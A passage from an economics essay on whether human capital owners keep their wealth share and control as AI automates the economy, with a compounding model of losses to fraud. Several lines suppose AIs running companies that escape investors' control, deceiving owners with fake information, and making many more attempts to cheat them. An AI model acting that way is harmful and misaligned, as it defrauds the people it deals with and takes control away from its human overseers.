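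Millidge gives several reasons. The most productive capital changed from farmland to factories and railways, and much of the growth went to new firms that existing owners had no stake in. Owners could not easily buy a little of everything, and he points out that even today nobody can invest in every start-up. They also could not charge industrialists the full value of their land, because a landlord who understood wheat yields did not know how much a factory on the same site would earn.

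Small losses to newcomers compound. If existing owners keep 99% of their share in each round of growth, they have about 37% of their original share after 100 rounds. If they keep half, which Millidge thinks is closer to reality, they have about 0.1% after ten. He doesn't say how long a round lasts, though he expects faster growth to shorten it. Humans may still do well, since he thinks nearly everyone could become much richer in absolute terms while the human share of the economy shrank towards zero. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses his comparison to illustrate a peaceful transition.

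The abuse evidence has little bearing on most of this, because landowners declined without anyone deceiving them. It bears directly on his last reason, that investors have little control over the managers who run their companies. Managers know more about the business and care more about it than someone who owns a tiny part of hundreds of firms. Millidge expects the problem to become much worse when AIs run the companies, so humans could lose practical control long before they lost ownership. An older owner whose son runs her accounts is in the same position on a small scale.

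Others in online debates argue that capital will keep its value but owners may lose the ability to verify what they own. In one scenario, malicious software shows an investor a false version of the internet, with convincing news reports that her shares have collapsed. She cannot tell whether to sell, or whether the police officer who answers her call is real. In a less dramatic version, large shareholders buy out small ones at a low price through legal steps that the small ones cannot assess.

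Elder abuse cases are most directly relevant to this argument. Fake trading platforms already show victims profits that do not exist, and some relatives decide which letters a dependent owner sees. But deceiving an owner doesn't change the official shareholder register. To take the shares, a thief would still need to get the owner's signature or password, or corrupt the register itself.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel are much more confident that capital will keep its owners rich. Today, extra machines become less useful when there are too few workers to run them, which lowers the return on capital and raises wages. Once robots can do all the work, a shortage of workers no longer has this effect, and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. The richest people at that point, or their heirs, could then own almost everything, particularly if they save heavily and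 invest for the long run.

Trammell and Patel expect some owners to do better than others. The share of US corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and small investors usually cannot buy into these firms. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, and an ordinary house contributes little to an automated economy. But Trammell and Patel think people with the same budget will eventually be able to buy equally good investment advice from AIs.

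The abuse evidence bears on that expectation. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists assumptions he thinks the essay leaves unstated, including that humans will keep holding most capital, have their property respected, and invest sensibly although their minds are "overmatched". He agrees that the conclusion about inequality follows if all of these assumptions are true. Elder financial abuse gives a reason to doubt that outmatched owners would always get honest advice, even if good advice were on sale to everyone. It is not evidence about whether robots will make capital more productive or how unequal human owners would become.

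### Thirty years of losses

The compounding formula shows how theft and falling behind would combine. All the rates here are assumptions. A drain rate of 0.1% is close to the highest estimate for older Americans, and 1% is close to the worst case calculated earlier for people with dementia. A rate of 5% represents far more effective extraction and has no basis in the evidence on elder abuse.

Suppose an owner starts with $500,000, spends none of it, and lives in an economy whose total wealth grows by 10% a year. If *g* is that growth rate, *r* her return and *d* the drain rate, the fraction of her original share that she keeps after *t* years is:

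((1 + r − d) / (1 + g))^t

The table covers two cases. In one, she earns 4% a year, perhaps because her money is in a house and older firms. In the other, she owns a fund that keeps pace with the whole economy.

| Assumed drain rate | Her wealth after 30 years, earning 4% | Share she keeps, earning 4% | Share she keeps, earning 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.62 million | 18.6% | 100% |
| 0.1% | $1.58 million | 18.1% | 97% |
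| 1% | $1.21 million | 13.9% | 76% |
| 5% | $370,000 | 4.2% | 25% |

At a 4% return, a drain of 0.1% hardly matters. Even with no theft, she keeps less than a fifth of her original share because the rest of the economy has grown faster than her fund, which is Millidge's concern. If her fund keeps pace with growth, only extraction reduces her share, and a 5% drain cuts it by three quarters. She would still have about $2.2 million, more than four times what she started with.

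High returns therefore protect her standard of living better than they protect her share. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%, so most owners might still grow richer despite a severe drain. But the drain rate could also rise, since faster AIs could make more attempts to cheat each owner.

Ordinary spending reduces an owner's share in the same way as theft. If she earned 10% and spent 3% of her wealth each year, and lost nothing to abuse, she would keep about 44% of her original share after 30 years. Humans without wages would have to live on their capital, while AIs that spent little on themselves could reinvest nearly everything.

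A smaller share won't necessarily hurt her if the things she wants become cheap, but it would matter for anything in limited supply. Suppose a plot of land costs $400,000 today, which she can afford, and its price rises with the economy at 10% a year. After 30 years it would cost about $7 million, while at a 4% return she would have $1.62 million even if nobody had ever stolen from her. Millidge raises the similar possibility that AIs could outbid humans for energy, which both need.
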